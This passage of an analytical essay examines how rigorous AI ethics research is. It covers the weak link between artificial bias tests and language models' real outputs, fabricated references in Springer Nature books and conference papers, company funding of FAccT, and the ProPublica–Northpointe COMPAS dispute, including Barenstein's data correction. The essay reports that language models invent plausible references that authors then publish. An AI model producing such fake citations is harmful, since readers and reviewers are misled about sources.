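A strange test could still be useful if models that do badly on it also treat people badly. Lum, Anthis and colleagues (2024), in *Bias in Language Models*, checked this for gender and occupation. They gave seven language models three typical artificial tests. In one, they gave the model the beginning of a sentence, such as "accountant is", and compared the probabilities of male and female words coming next. Then they had the same models write bedtime stories about children who grow up to have various jobs, descriptions of imaginary customers, and exercises for people learning English.

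The model that looked least biased on an artificial test was the least biased in the realistic writing only as often as chance would predict. A model's bias on one of the three writing tasks also largely failed to predict its bias on the others. This second finding suggests that the problem may lie partly in the concept of gender bias itself. If a model can be even-handed in bedtime stories and biased in descriptions of customers, there may be no general "gender bias" for a test to measure, and a company would have to test each use separately.

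*Status Association Does Not Reliably Predict Decision Leakage* (Abdullah X, 2026) tested eight newer models, including GPT-5.4 Mini, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.6 Flash. The study used Chilean surnames, some of which are much more common in rich neighbourhoods of Santiago than in poor ones. Given only a surname, the models first divided 100 points among possible answers about the person's school and university. Then they scored invented applicants for university places, jobs, research fellowships and legal aid. Each applicant appeared several times with the same qualifications but different names.

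Seven of the eight models clearly gave elite surnames higher status scores than common surnames. For Gemini 3.6 Flash the difference was 62 points, yet its scores for applicants hardly changed with the surname. In five models, including Gemini, the surname's effect on applicant scores was reliably smaller than a tenth of a standard deviation, the limit Abdullah X had set in advance for a negligible effect. The results for the other three were imprecise or close to the limit, and none consistently favoured the elite names.

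Abdullah X also reports a correlation of only 0.20 between the strength of a model's association and its effect on decisions. This is weak evidence because, with eight models, the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about −0.6 to 0.8, so the true relation could be strong or even negative. Nearly all the effects on decisions were also tiny, which left very little for the associations to predict. The more informative result is that a model can have a very strong association that barely affects its decisions. Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues, whom Abdullah X cites, had earlier compared the two kinds of measure in hundreds of trained models and also found no reliable correlation.

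A human recruiter in Santiago may know which surnames are common among the rich and still judge applicants on their qualifications. Knowing this is different from discriminating, and a test that forces a model to guess from a surname mainly measures that knowledge. When Abdullah X allowed the models to say that a surname was not enough information, four of them always said so.

This doesn't show that current models treat everyone equally. The invented applicants had clear evidence of their merits, and a model might rely more on names if the evidence were weaker. Abdullah X cites two studies from 2024 in which changing the names on job applications altered language models' recommendations. Those studies measured decisions directly, so they bear directly on discrimination.

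### Who found the faults

People who work on AI ethics found most of these faults themselves. Su Lin Blodgett led both the survey and the audit and also co-wrote *Rigor in AI*. Kristian Lum, who led the study of bedtime stories, co-wrote *It's COMPASlicated* (Bao, Zhou and colleagues, 2021), which criticises fairness researchers for routinely testing their algorithms on ProPublica's COMPAS data. These papers are themselves careful bias research, so a critic who uses them to show that bias research is careless also has to count them as counterexamples.

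But people do not always act on published corrections. Lum and colleagues took one of their artificial tests from a 2023 discussion of bias in the latest language models. That discussion used the WinoBias sentences two years after the audit had found problems in most of them.

Poor construct validity is also a problem outside ethics research. Abdullah X cites a review of 445 language model benchmarks by Bean and colleagues, who found recurring weaknesses in how the benchmarks define and score abstract qualities. The review did not compare ethics benchmarks with the rest, so it can't show which are worse. But someone who rejects bias research because its tests are badly defined should be equally suspicious of a test said to measure "reasoning".

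### Invented references

It is more embarrassing for reviewers and editors to miss a reference to an article that doesn't exist than a test that measures the wrong thing, because looking up a reference takes a minute and noticing a flawed test takes hard thought. Language models often invent such references by combining plausible titles with the names of real researchers.

*Publisher under fire after 'fake' citations found in AI ethics guide* (The Times, December 2025) described *Social, Ethical and Legal Aspects of Generative AI*, a book that the academic publisher Springer Nature was selling for £125. The book cites an article in the "Harvard AI Journal", which does not exist. Guillaume Cabanac, a computer scientist who specialises in detecting fake papers, could not trace at least 11 of the 21 citations in the first chapter or 8 of the 11 in the fourth. Nathan Camp of New Mexico State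 University checked the book separately and reached similar conclusions.

Another six chapters appeared accurate. Different people wrote each chapter, so the bad references are little evidence about the other authors, though they do reflect on the editors responsible for the whole book. The Times reports "dozens" of apparently invented citations, but its figures for the two chapters add up to 19.

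Springer Nature told The Times that it was investigating as a priority, and that a small number of problems may slip past its checks. There seems to be no public record of its conclusions. AI Incident Database's *Incident 1309*, an entry in a public catalogue of harms involving AI, still listed no retraction in August 2026. According to Retraction Watch's *Springer Nature to start issuing expressions of concern for books* (2026), the publisher will now attach public warnings to books it has doubts about. Springer Nature opened 210 investigations into books in 2025, when it published about 14,500, and another 81 by mid-April 2026. These cover plagiarism, disputed authorship and other problems as well as AI.

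The other case critics can cite is an article in the *Journal of Academic Ethics*, also a Springer Nature publication. Retraction Watch, a news site about withdrawn research, reported that at least 19 of the article's 29 references appeared to be fabricated. Erja Moore, an independent researcher in Finland, discovered this when she tried to read some of them. Eleven of the apparently fabricated references were to the *Journal of Business Ethics*, which Springer Nature also publishes, so it could have checked them against its own records.

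One author admitted using ChatGPT to generate the references but said that the research and data were real. That may be true, but readers have to trust the word of people who cited articles they cannot have read. Springer Nature said that it was looking into the matter and that simple tools for detecting invented references can raise false alarms.

This article is about whistleblowing by people with disabilities in Ethiopian public education. It has an ethical subject and appeared in an ethics journal, but it is not research on AI ethics. Pairing it with the book makes a good headline about ethicists who cheat, but only the book concerns the field.

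### Whether the problem is special to ethics

Machine learning researchers know better than most people that language models invent references, and some of them still publish the results. *Mastering Machine Learning*, another Springer Nature book, had 46 references, of which the publisher could not verify 25. It retracted the book, as Retraction Watch (2025) reported. Conference papers allow a better comparison, because someone has checked large numbers of them:

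- *Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review* (2026) cites an analysis that found fabricated citations in at least 53 of the 5,290 papers accepted by NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, in 2025. That is about 1 per cent.
- Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe (2026), in *HalluCitation Matters*, examined every paper from three NLP conferences in 2024 and 2025. Nearly 300 contained at least one reference to a work that does not exist, and half of those papers came from the most recent conference.
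- *Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?* (2026) checked 50 survey papers about AI and found 13 fabricated references. All of them were in four papers, two of which contained 11.
- *Testing Our Foundations* (2026) found 30 invented references in 14 papers on computing education. At the largest conference it examined, the number rose from 3 in 2025 to 17 in 2026.

Nobody seems to have done a similar count for FAccT or AIES, so no one can say whether AI ethics does better or worse. At the NeurIPS rate, about three of the papers that FAccT accepted in 2026 would contain invented references. The two chapters in the Springer Nature book are no basis for estimating the field's rate, because reporters write about a book when they have reason to think something is wrong with it.

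The percentages are not strictly comparable either. A NeurIPS paper with one false reference counts the same as a chapter in which most references are false. Detection also varies. In the computing education study, software and initial checks flagged 464 references as suspicious, but only 30 remained suspect after a cautious check by hand, which supports the publisher's warning about false alarms. Checks can also miss false references. An earlier version of the audit of survey papers extracted no citations from 16 of them, including three that contained nine of the 13 fabrications.

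Accusations against individuals need the same caution. Retraction Watch's *Misconduct case dropped against AI expert after claims of AI use* (September 2026) reported that Sweden's national committee on research misconduct had dismissed a case against Virginia Dignum, a professor of responsible AI. The case followed allegations that a book by Dignum contained invented references, which Dignum denied.

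Fake references also appear in fields unrelated to AI. Retraction Watch's *Publisher retracts editorial by education journal’s editors for fake references* (2026) concerns an opinion piece about academic freedom by a journal's own editors. Retraction Watch's *A year later, Springer Nature journal hasn’t updated article with fake reference* (2026) describes an article in a pharmaceutical journal that credits one of the site's founders with a nonexistent *Nature* paper. The most likely common cause is that authors everywhere now have a tool that writes convincing fake references, while most reviewers still assume references are real.

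Publishers could catch many of these cases by requiring a link or identification number for each reference and checking automatically that it leads to the right work. This would take little effort, but it would miss the more familiar error of citing a real source that doesn't support the claim. For example, Munn's article, which misreports a real experiment on codes of ethics, would pass the check.

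## Company funding, advocacy and independence

Some critics object to the motives behind AI ethics more than to its methods. One group says technology companies have bought the field, and another says it is political activism presented as research. These charges conflict, since most of the activists want to restrict the companies, but each could be true of part of the field.

### Do companies pay for nearly all of it?

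Tafani (2022) makes the first charge in its boldest form in *What's wrong with "AI ethics" narratives*, published in an Italian journal of political philosophy. Tafani calls it well known that AI ethics, as a field of research, is "promoted and funded almost entirely by Big Tech". Two of the three sources cited for this are New Statesman articles about company funding of policy institutes and academics. Such articles can show that companies fund some people in the field, but not what share of the field they fund.

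The third source, *The Grey Hoodie Project* (Abdalla and Abdalla, 2020), counted company ties among computer science professors at Toronto, MIT, Stanford and Berkeley, leaving out retired professors and those who mainly teach. Abdalla and Abdalla searched the professors' CVs and websites for links to 14 companies, including Google, Microsoft, Amazon, Facebook and OpenAI. Professors counted as directly funded if they had ever won a grant or award from one of these companies. "Any tie" also covered professors who had ever worked for one of the companies, even as an intern or consultant, or whose doctoral or postdoctoral research one had helped pay for. Professors counted as working on ethics if they had published at least one paper on the ethics or social effects of AI between January 2015 and April 2020.

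| Professors | Total | Directly funded, of those with known funding | Any tie, of those with known ties |
|---|---|---|---|
| All computer science | 267 | 77 of 149 (52%) | 125 of 148 (84%) |
| Working on AI | 135 | 48 of 83 (58%) | 75 of 85 (88%) |
| At least one ethics paper | 49 | 19 of 33 (58%) | 32 of 33 (97%) |

The percentages leave out professors who published too little about their funding. The ethics group had 16 such professors, so the true share with direct funding could be from 39 to 71 per cent.

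Abdalla and Abdalla point out that company funding is more common in the ethics group than in computer science overall. But it is no more common there than among AI professors generally. The gap in "any tie" between those two groups is nine percentage points, or about three people in a group of 33. The count therefore gives little reason to think that companies single out ethicists.

It also doesn't measure how much of each professor's research the companies paid for. A professor who won a small prize from Google counts the same as one whose whole laboratory depends on Google's money. The sample contains no philosophy, law or sociology departments, and Abdalla and Abdalla warn that their results do not apply to all academics. Mohamed Abdalla, who discloses a past internship at Google, would have a tie by their definition.

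The claim has grown with repetition. *Confronting Power and Corporate Capture at the FAccT Conference* (Young, Katell and Krafft, 2022) cites the count as showing that "a large majority" of AI ethics faculty at top American computer science departments have received company funding. But one of the four departments is Canadian, and 58 per cent of the faculty whose funding is known had received it directly from companies. Tafani's article uses the same count to support a claim about nearly all the funding of an entire interdisciplinary field.

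In their statements, FAccT's organisers describe more varied funding and company ties. The law professor Aziz Huq reports no corporate or government funding, and the philosopher Seth Lazar has a fellowship from the Australian Research Council. Sarah Fox had support from the US National Science Foundation as a doctoral student and also interned at Intel, Microsoft and Google. Three people are too few to generalise from, but Fox's career shows that someone can have company ties without depending on companies for research money.

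So Tafani's claim goes far beyond its evidence. The count supports the narrower claim that company ties are very common among computer scientists at four leading universities, whether or not they write about ethics.

### Company ties at FAccT

Young and colleagues listed the FAccT conference's sponsors, examined one paper in detail, and looked for committee members who gave a technology company as their affiliation. They found at least one such member on the Executive Committee and at least nine on the larger Steering Committee. They did not count the other members who had company grants or past jobs in the industry, nor did they count how many FAccT papers had company funding.

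FAccT then commissioned its own review. In *FAccT Sponsorship Policy Review*, Barocas and Hildebrandt (2023) found that two of the six Executive Committee members and 18 of the 72 Steering Committee members had ties to frequent sponsors. Seven of those 18 had ties to Microsoft, including Barocas, whose conflict of interest the review acknowledges.

According to the review, sponsors contributed $365,000 in 2022, with 71 per cent coming from companies and the rest from foundations. The conference cost $786,500, so companies paid for about a third of it. That is far from "almost entirely", but enough to make the organisers dependent on company money. Registration fees brought in $187,000, less than half the cost of essentials such as the venue. Refusing company money would also make it harder for some people to attend, because sponsorship helps pay for the travel grants and lower fees they rely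 on.

In 2022 the Steering Committee rejected Google and Meta as sponsors but accepted DeepMind, which has the same parent company as Google. By 2025 Meta was a sponsor again. ACM's *World's Leading AI Ethics Experts Gather in Athens* (2025) names nine backers of that year's conference, seven of them companies: Amazon, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Sony and TikTok. It gives no amounts, so readers cannot tell whether the companies' share of the funding has risen since 2022. Barocas and Hildebrandt had recommended publishing each sponsor's contribution online. Under FAccT's *Sponsorship Policy*, the organisers present a projected budget at a meeting during the conference and later post the final figures in its Slack workspace.

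Schmidt Sciences, a philanthropy co-founded by the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, was another of the 2025 backers. Replacing company funding with foundation funding would not necessarily make the conference independent of the industry. Barocas and Hildebrandt note that many foundations depend on fortunes made in the industry and invest in the same companies.

FAccT does not let sponsors choose papers or speakers or decide how the organisers spend the money. This prevents direct interference, but researchers may still avoid topics that might annoy a future employer. A sponsor that gives $75,000 gets eight free places and the contact details of attendees who agree to share them.

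The paper that Young and colleagues examined is a 2021 audit of Pymetrics, a company whose software scores job applicants. Christo Wilson and colleagues at Northeastern University tested whether the software met the "four-fifths" standard in American employment guidelines. If 50 out of 100 men pass a selection test, for example, at least 40 out of 100 women should pass. The software met the standard. Pymetrics had funded the university team, set the limits of the audit and employed four of the paper's eight authors, including its chief executive. Wilson was on FAccT's Executive Committee when the conference accepted the paper.

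The published paper disclosed the funding and the limits, and stated that Pymetrics had not altered the methods or results. But FAccT did not require full funding disclosures during review that year, so the reviewers may not have known who paid. Young and colleagues object mainly to the narrow definition of fairness and to the arrangement itself. They also doubt that the authors would have submitted the paper if the software had failed, which is plausible but speculative.

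Pymetrics later advertised its software as "independently audited". This looks like ethics washing by Pymetrics, but it isn't evidence about the quality of the research, because a company can exaggerate a sound audit as easily as a bad one.

### Google and Timnit Gebru

A company has the most direct control over research when it employs the researcher. In 2020 Timnit Gebru, who co-led Google's Ethical AI team, wrote a paper with colleagues and outside academics about the risks of large language models. Managers asked her to withdraw it or remove the names of Google employees. She asked who had objected and why, and set conditions for staying. In December Google announced it had accepted her resignation. Gebru said she had not resigned and that Google had fired her.

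Jeff Dean, then head of Google's AI research, told staff that the authors had submitted the paper for internal review one day before the deadline instead of the required two weeks. He also said the paper ignored relevant research, including work on making models more efficient and less biased. Gebru's supporters replied that Google rarely enforced the two-week rule, and they saw the objections as an excuse to suppress criticism of a technology important to Google's business. Young and colleagues also describe the episode as an attempt at censorship.

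Dean may have been right that the paper left out relevant work. That is a normal complaint from a reviewer, and authors can usually answer it by adding a section. But both accounts agree on the most important fact here, that managers could stop Google's employees from putting their names to a paper on a technology Google sells. Abdalla and Abdalla also cite a Reuters report, based on internal documents, that Google had told some of its scientists to "strike a positive tone" and to consult its policy and public relations teams on certain topics.

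FAccT published the paper in 2021, so Google did not prevent its publication. A paper written only by Google employees might never have appeared. One dispute cannot show how often companies block research, but it is a reason not to assume that company researchers found nothing to criticise when their laboratories publish no critical papers.

### The charge of activism

The crudest version of the second charge is that researchers with political commitments cannot be trusted. A better version does not accuse anyone of dishonesty:

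1. Many people join AI ethics because they already believe that AI systems harm disadvantaged groups.
2. These people review one another's papers and choose the conference speakers.
3. They are therefore likely to accept a study that finds harm more readily than an equally good study that finds none.
4. If so, the literature will exaggerate the harm, even if every author is honest.

There is good evidence for the first step, at least at FAccT. Young and colleagues want many more activists and advocates at the conference, perhaps a majority, and regret that researchers are missing a chance to coordinate political action. *Taking Stock at FAccT*, a paper about how to run the conference, calls FAccT "a key space for activists and scholars". In *New Paper Alert (plus a fun talk involving youth + AI)*, boyd (2026) introduces a FAccT paper that treats AI as a project its funders and developers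 use to try to sustain "networks of power and wealth". Ben Green and Kathy Pham say in their editorial for *Technology Ethics in Action* (2021), a special issue of the *Journal of Social Computing*, that they want to serve "a more just society", and they sign it "In solidarity".

One reply is that researchers can declare their values and still use sound methods. Many epidemiologists study smoking because they want fewer people to die of it, and this does not make their figures wrong. Declaring a commitment also helps readers, who then know where to look for mistakes.

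Another reply is that supposedly neutral work also contains values. Birhane, Kalluri and colleagues studied highly cited papers from leading machine learning conferences and found that the papers' most prominently stated values included performance, generalisation (working well on new data) and efficiency. Someone who ranks two systems by accuracy alone has decided that accuracy matters more than, say, how the errors fall on different groups. The study also found company ties, through authors' employers or funding, in nearly 80 per cent of the papers from 2018 and 2019, according to *The tech industry controls CS conference funding. What are the dangers?*, a post for Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy.

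This shows that activists are not the only researchers with values, but some values threaten rigour more than others. Wanting a system to be efficient can determine which question a researcher asks and still leave the answer open. Wanting a study to show that a company has behaved badly, or that a client's product is fair, is more dangerous because it favours one answer. Political commitment undermines rigour when it affects how researchers weigh the evidence, and its presence alone does not show that this has happened.

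The third step matters most, and there is little evidence for it. FAccT accepted the Pymetrics audit, which reached a conclusion the company liked, so the conference does not reject good news about AI on principle.

FAccT's record is equally hard to reconcile with the view that companies control it. In 2022, when DeepMind, Amazon and Sony were among its largest sponsors, it published a paper by Young and colleagues attacking company sponsorship. AIES had published Abdalla and Abdalla's paper the year before. FAccT also published the study by Birhane, Kalluri and colleagues after NeurIPS had rejected it. CITP's *Recommendations for introducing greater safeguards and transparency into CS conference funding* treats that rejection as a sign that machine learning researchers marginalise critical work, but NeurIPS rejects most of the papers it receives, so one rejection is weak evidence.

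Young and colleagues argue that critical papers help FAccT pass as a conference without industry support, and so lend authority to the company-funded work beside them. That may be true, but if both a shortage and an abundance of criticism are taken as evidence that companies control the conference, no possible programme could count against the claim.

### What a motive can show

Both charges rely on the inference that a claim should not be believed if the people making it have a motive for making it. Companies use this reasoning too. When the Campaign for Accountability, a pressure group, criticised Google for funding academics, Google replied that the group had money from Oracle, a rival. Abdalla and Abdalla observe that, in giving this reply, Google accepted their view that company money distorts research.

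Oracle's motive gave readers a reason to check the report, but it could not make the report's facts false. Similarly, if all the premises of a moral argument are on the page, readers can examine them without knowing who paid the author. An empirical study requires more trust, because readers cannot see which questions the researchers did not ask or which results they did not publish.

Suppose researchers carry out 40 honest audits of hiring programs and find discrimination in 20. If the companies allow all 20 favourable audits to be published but only five of the unfavourable ones, 80 per cent of the published audits will be favourable. Even if every audit is accurate, a reader will underestimate how often the audits found discrimination. Reviewers who dislike the companies could produce the opposite error by rejecting favourable audits.

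There is good evidence of this kind of bias in medicine. Young and colleagues cite reviews showing that trials funded by drug companies are more likely to report results that favour the sponsor, though their methods can be sound. The causes include selective publication and biased interpretation. The tobacco industry also influenced which questions scientists asked. It paid for real research on heredity, the basic biology of cancer and whether keeping pet birds causes lung disease, while its lawyers turned down proposals that acknowledged the dangers of smoking.

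Neither Young and colleagues nor Abdalla and Abdalla make a similar comparison for AI ethics. Abdalla and Abdalla suggest that company money helps explain why so much fairness research treats social problems as technical ones, but they did not compare what funded and unfunded professors wrote. Computer scientists tend to look for technical solutions whoever funds them. In one case Abdalla and Abdalla mention, the industry funded academics who had already taken positions it liked. The money may not have changed their minds, but it probably helped them publish more.

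Researchers could get better evidence by comparing the conclusions of company-funded and independent studies of the same systems, using raters who do not know who funded each study. Auditors could register every audit before starting it, so that others could see which results were never published. A conference could test for political bias by sending reviewers two versions of a paper with identical methods and opposite results, and checking whether they give higher scores to the version that reports harm.

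Bias in the choice of questions is harder to detect. In a survey reported in *Four Years of FAccT* (2022), one FAccT participant said that some questions "are not asked or are difficult to ask" in industrial research. Comparing the topics that company and university researchers study could help check this, but it would miss topics that neither group studies, for instance because companies avoid them and only companies have the data.

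Most of these tests need reliable information about funding, which is often missing. *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* (2025) reports that researchers with company funding regularly fail to disclose it, and that some have edited or reviewed research relevant to their funders. In several cases, authors disclosed industry funding but still declared no competing interests. The paper's explanation is that many researchers do not think such ties matter. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) found that a prominent article on AI policy did not disclose the company affiliations of five of its 17 authors, including a vice president at Meta. The article was a policy proposal, not AI ethics research, but regulation could affect those companies.

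### Ethics bashing

The legal scholar Elettra Bietti coined "ethics bashing", as a counterpart to ethics washing, to describe dismissing all work on ethics because companies misuse it. She argues for a middle ground between the two. In *Economies of Virtue*, Phan, Goldenfein and colleagues (2022) regard many of the criticisms that lead to ethics bashing as fair, but explain why researchers who are not corporate stooges take company money. Australian universities, for example, have lost public funding, and only about 17 per cent of applicants win the country's leading grant for early-career researchers. Phan and colleagues acknowledge that they had career reasons for choosing their subject, because universities expected them to win grants and AI ethics was easy to fund. Their project began with a grant of 9,000 Australian dollars from an academy that relies largely on public money.

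Distrusting all researchers with company ties or political commitments would mean discarding some of the best work in the field. Barocas and Hildebrandt list Solon Barocas and Alexandra Olteanu as employees of Microsoft Research. Barocas helped write the survey that found weak links between what bias papers measured and the harms they warned about, and Olteanu led the work on the six aspects of rigour. Excluding researchers with political commitments would also rule out the survey of FAccT and AIES papers by Birhane and colleagues, in which two people independently rated nearly every paper.

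Readers can adjust how much they conclude from a study. The Pymetrics audit is reasonable evidence that the software met the four-fifths standard when the researchers tested it. It is poor evidence that the software is fair in any wider sense, because the company set the limits of the audit. It also cannot show how many other companies commissioned audits and kept the results private.

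## When journalism supplies the evidence: the COMPAS investigation

Pymetrics could set the limits of its audit because the researchers needed its cooperation. In 2016 ProPublica tested COMPAS without relying on its maker, by requesting the scores from a sheriff's office in Florida, which has strong open-records laws. The data ProPublica published became some of the most widely used in research on fair algorithms, so any mistake in them was likely to spread to later studies.

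COMPAS (Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions) is a program developed by Northpointe, a company now called Equivant. In Broward County, Florida, staff usually go through a questionnaire with defendants within a day of their arrival in jail. It has more than 130 questions, including one about whether there is much crime in the defendant's neighbourhood, and staff fill in some of the answers from official records. The program turns the answers into scores from 1 to 10 for the risk of reoffending, of violence and of missing a court date. The county used the scores mainly to decide whether to release people before trial.

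### How ProPublica tested the scores

Independent checks on such programs were scarce. *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* (Larson, Mattu and colleagues, 2016) cites a 2013 review of 19 risk assessment methods. Most had been tested in only one or two American studies, often by their own developers.

The reporters obtained the scores of all 18,610 people whom the county had assessed in 2013 and 2014, and kept the 11,757 who were assessed before trial. They downloaded about 80,000 criminal records from the county clerk's website and matched them to the scores by name and date of birth. In a random sample of 400 cases, 3.75 per cent of the matches were wrong. For most of the analysis, "reoffending" meant a new arrest within two years, not counting traffic tickets or arrests for missing a hearing.

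COMPAS labels each score low, medium or high. The reporters treated a medium or high score as a prediction that the person would reoffend, and compared the predictions with the arrest records. The counts below come from *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (Barenstein, 2019).

| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Medium or high score, new arrest | 1,369 | 505 |
| Medium or high score, no new arrest | 805 | 349 |
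| Low score, new arrest | 532 | 461 |
| Low score, no new arrest | 990 | 1,139 |
| Total | 3,696 | 2,454 |

ProPublica's main finding was that, among defendants who had no new arrest, Black defendants were more likely than white defendants to have a medium or high score. Of the 1,795 Black defendants in this group, 805 had such a score, a false positive rate of 45 per cent. The rate for white defendants was 23 per cent (349 of 1,488). The false negative rate, which is the share of defendants with a new arrest who had received a low score, was higher for white defendants, at 48 per cent compared with 28 per cent for Black defendants.

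The headline called the software "biased against blacks". That is a broad conclusion to draw from one county, and the word "biased" needs a definition. But the reporters published their method, data and code, and disclosed the matching errors, which let other people check the result. Their work was better documented than some of the research papers discussed earlier.

### The replies from Northpointe and Flores

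Northpointe replied with a different measure, the positive predictive value, which here is the share of people with a medium or high score who were arrested again. It was 63 per cent for Black defendants (1,369 of 2,174) and 59 per cent for white defendants (505 of 854). Because these shares were similar, Northpointe argued that a score meant much the same whatever the defendant's race. If anything, the small difference suggests that the scores were slightly harsh on white defendants.

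Northpointe's best evidence, the figures of 59 and 63 per cent, had already appeared in ProPublica's own article. The figures are the rates at which a medium or high score was followed by a new arrest, but Larson and colleagues wrongly described them as the rates at which the program made mistakes.

*False Positives, False Negatives, and False Analyses* was a second reply, by three criminal justice researchers, Flores, Bechtel and Lowenkamp, one of whom worked for the administrative office of the federal courts. They used a standard from educational and psychological testing, under which a test is biased if the same score predicts different results for different groups. Among people with low scores, 29 per cent of white defendants and 35 per cent of Black defendants were arrested again. The figures were 53 and 56 per cent for medium scores, and 73 and 75 per cent for high scores. They concluded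 that there was no evidence of racial bias.

They also criticised the reporters' analysis, with mixed success. One good point was that ProPublica treated the scores as working differently for the two races when the statistical test for this had a p-value of 0.0578, which narrowly misses the usual threshold of 0.05. With more than 10,000 people in the sample, such a result is weak evidence.

Flores and colleagues are less convincing when they say that ProPublica tested COMPAS on the wrong people. Northpointe designed the reoffending score for people under supervision after their cases were over, not for those awaiting trial. But Broward County used it on people awaiting trial, so it was reasonable to test how well it worked on them, and the objection is at least as much a criticism of the county.

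They also objected that ProPublica had combined medium and high scores. In their own version of ProPublica's analysis, the false positive rates were 42 per cent for Black defendants and 22 per cent for white defendants. When they counted only high scores as predictions of reoffending, the rates fell to 14 and 5 per cent. This made the relative difference larger, with the rate for Black defendants rising from about twice the rate for white defendants to nearly three times.

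Flores and colleagues acknowledge that their reply had not been through blind peer review. They end by suggesting that ProPublica's journalists are better equipped to report research than to do it. This is a strange verdict, because ProPublica's main finding also appears in the reply's own tables.

### Why both sides could be right

The two sides did not disagree about the counts. They divided them differently, and the results are connected by a formula that Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, used to explain the dispute:

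FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

Here FPR is the false positive rate, p is the base rate (the share of the group with a new arrest), PPV is the positive predictive value and FNR is the false negative rate.

Suppose, for example, that a program has a PPV of 0.6 and an FNR of 0.4 in each of two groups of 1,000 people. In one group the base rate is 0.5, so 500 people reoffend. The program misses 40 per cent of them and correctly flags the other 300. Those 300 are 60 per cent of everyone it flags, so it flags 500 people, 200 of them wrongly. The other 500 people in the group do not reoffend, so the false positive rate is 200/500, or 40 per cent.

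In the other group the base rate is 0.3, so 300 people reoffend and the program correctly flags 180 of them. It flags 300 people in total, 120 of them wrongly. This group has 700 people who do not reoffend, so the false positive rate is 120/700, or about 17 per cent. A flag is equally likely to be correct in either group, and the program misses the same share of reoffenders in both, but its false positive rate is more than twice as high in the group with the higher base rate.

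In the Broward data, the base rates were 51 per cent for Black defendants and 39 per cent for white defendants. With the same PPV and FNR as in the example, the formula gives false positive rates of 42 and 26 per cent, close to the 45 and 23 per cent that ProPublica found. When base rates differ, an imperfect program with equal predictive values must have unequal false positive rates, unequal false negative rates, or both. Northpointe could not have removed the whole difference in error rates without giving up the equal predictive values it was defending.

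Jon Kleinberg, Sendhil Mullainathan and Manish Raghavan proved a related result at about the same time, which applies to the scores themselves without dividing them into low and high. If people with the same score are equally likely to reoffend in both groups, then the groups cannot have the same average score both among people who reoffend and among people who do not, unless the groups reoffend at the same rate or the predictions are perfect.

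These proofs show that the competing fairness criteria cannot all be met in a case like this one. They do not show that ProPublica was wrong, though they are sometimes taken to. Chouldechova stresses that fairness is a social and ethical concept, not a statistical one. A judge who sees a high score wants to know how far to trust it, and the positive predictive value helps the judge decide. A defendant who is not going to reoffend has more reason to care about the false positive rate, which is the chance of getting a high score anyway. To call the program fair or unfair, we need a moral premise about which of these measures matters more, or how to balance them.

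The answer may depend on what happens to people with high scores. If everyone with a medium or high score spent 30 extra days in jail, then among people who would have had no new arrest, Black defendants would spend about six more days in jail than white defendants on average, even though the scores are equally trustworthy. If the county instead used high scores to offer people drug treatment or help finding work, the same difference might benefit Black defendants.

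Reducing the difference has drawbacks too. Chouldechova calculates that to lower the Black false positive rate to the white one while keeping predictive values equal, the program would have to miss about 70 per cent of the Black defendants who were later arrested again, compared with 28 per cent in ProPublica's data. Another option is to set a different cut-off for each race, which Chouldechova thinks may sometimes be preferable. Many people would object to treating two defendants with the same score differently because of their race.

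*This Thing Called Fairness* (Mulligan, Kroll and colleagues, 2019) attributes the bitterness of the debate partly to people not saying how they were assessing fairness. If ProPublica had written that Black defendants who did not reoffend were more often wrongly rated as higher risk, and Northpointe had written that its scores were about equally reliable for Black and white defendants, there would have been much less to argue about.

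Both sides also used arrests to measure crime, which raises a problem of construct validity. Chouldechova cites FBI figures showing that police cleared only 46 per cent of violent crimes and 19.4 per cent of property crimes. If 500 people reoffend in each of two groups of 1,000, and police catch 80 per cent of them in one group and 60 per cent in the other, the records will show base rates of 40 and 30 per cent for identical behaviour. The formula would still hold for arrests, but it would be a poor defence of the program, because at least part of the difference in base rates would come from policing.

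ProPublica also could not compare the program's bias with that of judges working without it, because everyone in its data had a score. This is the comparison a county most needs, since a biased program could still be an improvement if judges are more biased without it. Flores and colleagues therefore worry that the report will put officials off risk assessment. They cite decades of research in which statistical predictions were more accurate than unaided professional judgement, but greater accuracy does not guarantee a smaller racial difference.

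### An error in the data

Three years later, Matias Barenstein, an economist at the US Federal Trade Commission who did this work independently, found a mistake in ProPublica's data that was unrelated to definitions of fairness. ProPublica had collected criminal records up to the end of March 2016, so it could follow people for two years only if the county had assessed them by 1 April 2014. It kept people assessed after that date if they had been arrested again, but removed them if they had not.

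For example, the data include someone assessed in December 2014 and arrested again in March 2015, but leave out someone assessed on the same day who was not arrested again. A hospital would exaggerate its death rate in the same way if it counted recent patients who had died but not those who were still alive. Because of this mistake, the 7,214 people in the file include 998 who should have been left out, all of whom had been arrested again.

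Barenstein removed them and recalculated the results:

| | As published | Corrected |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate, all defendants | 45.1% | 36.2% |
| Base rate, Black defendants | 51% | 43% |
| Base rate, white defendants | 39% | 30% |
| Positive predictive value, Black defendants | 63% | 55% |
| Positive predictive value, white defendants | 59% | 49% |
| False positive rate, Black defendants | 44.8% | 44.8% |
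| False positive rate, white defendants | 23.5% | 23.5% |

The mistake added only people with a new arrest, so it doesn't change the false positive rates, which are calculated from people without one. The false negative rates hardly change, because the added people had much the same mix of scores as the others with a new arrest. ProPublica's main finding therefore still holds.

The figures Northpointe relied on change more. In the corrected data, 48 per cent of all defendants with a medium or high score had no new arrest, up from 39 per cent. The gap between the predictive values for Black and white defendants also widens, from about four percentage points to six. The base rates still differ by race, so Chouldechova's explanation of the dispute holds.

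Researchers did not do much better than the journalists, so this episode is a weak argument for leaving statistics to researchers. Northpointe used the faulty data to criticise ProPublica without noticing the problem, as did Flores and colleagues, and Chouldechova's base rates come from the same data. Cynthia Rudin and colleagues rebuilt the data from ProPublica's original records in 2018 and may have avoided the mistake, but they did not point it out. Barenstein found it by plotting how many people the county had assessed each week, which takes a few minutes. Anyone could have done this because ProPublica had published its data. Outsiders cannot check COMPAS for similar mistakes because the data and model behind it are proprietary.

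### How a news story became a benchmark

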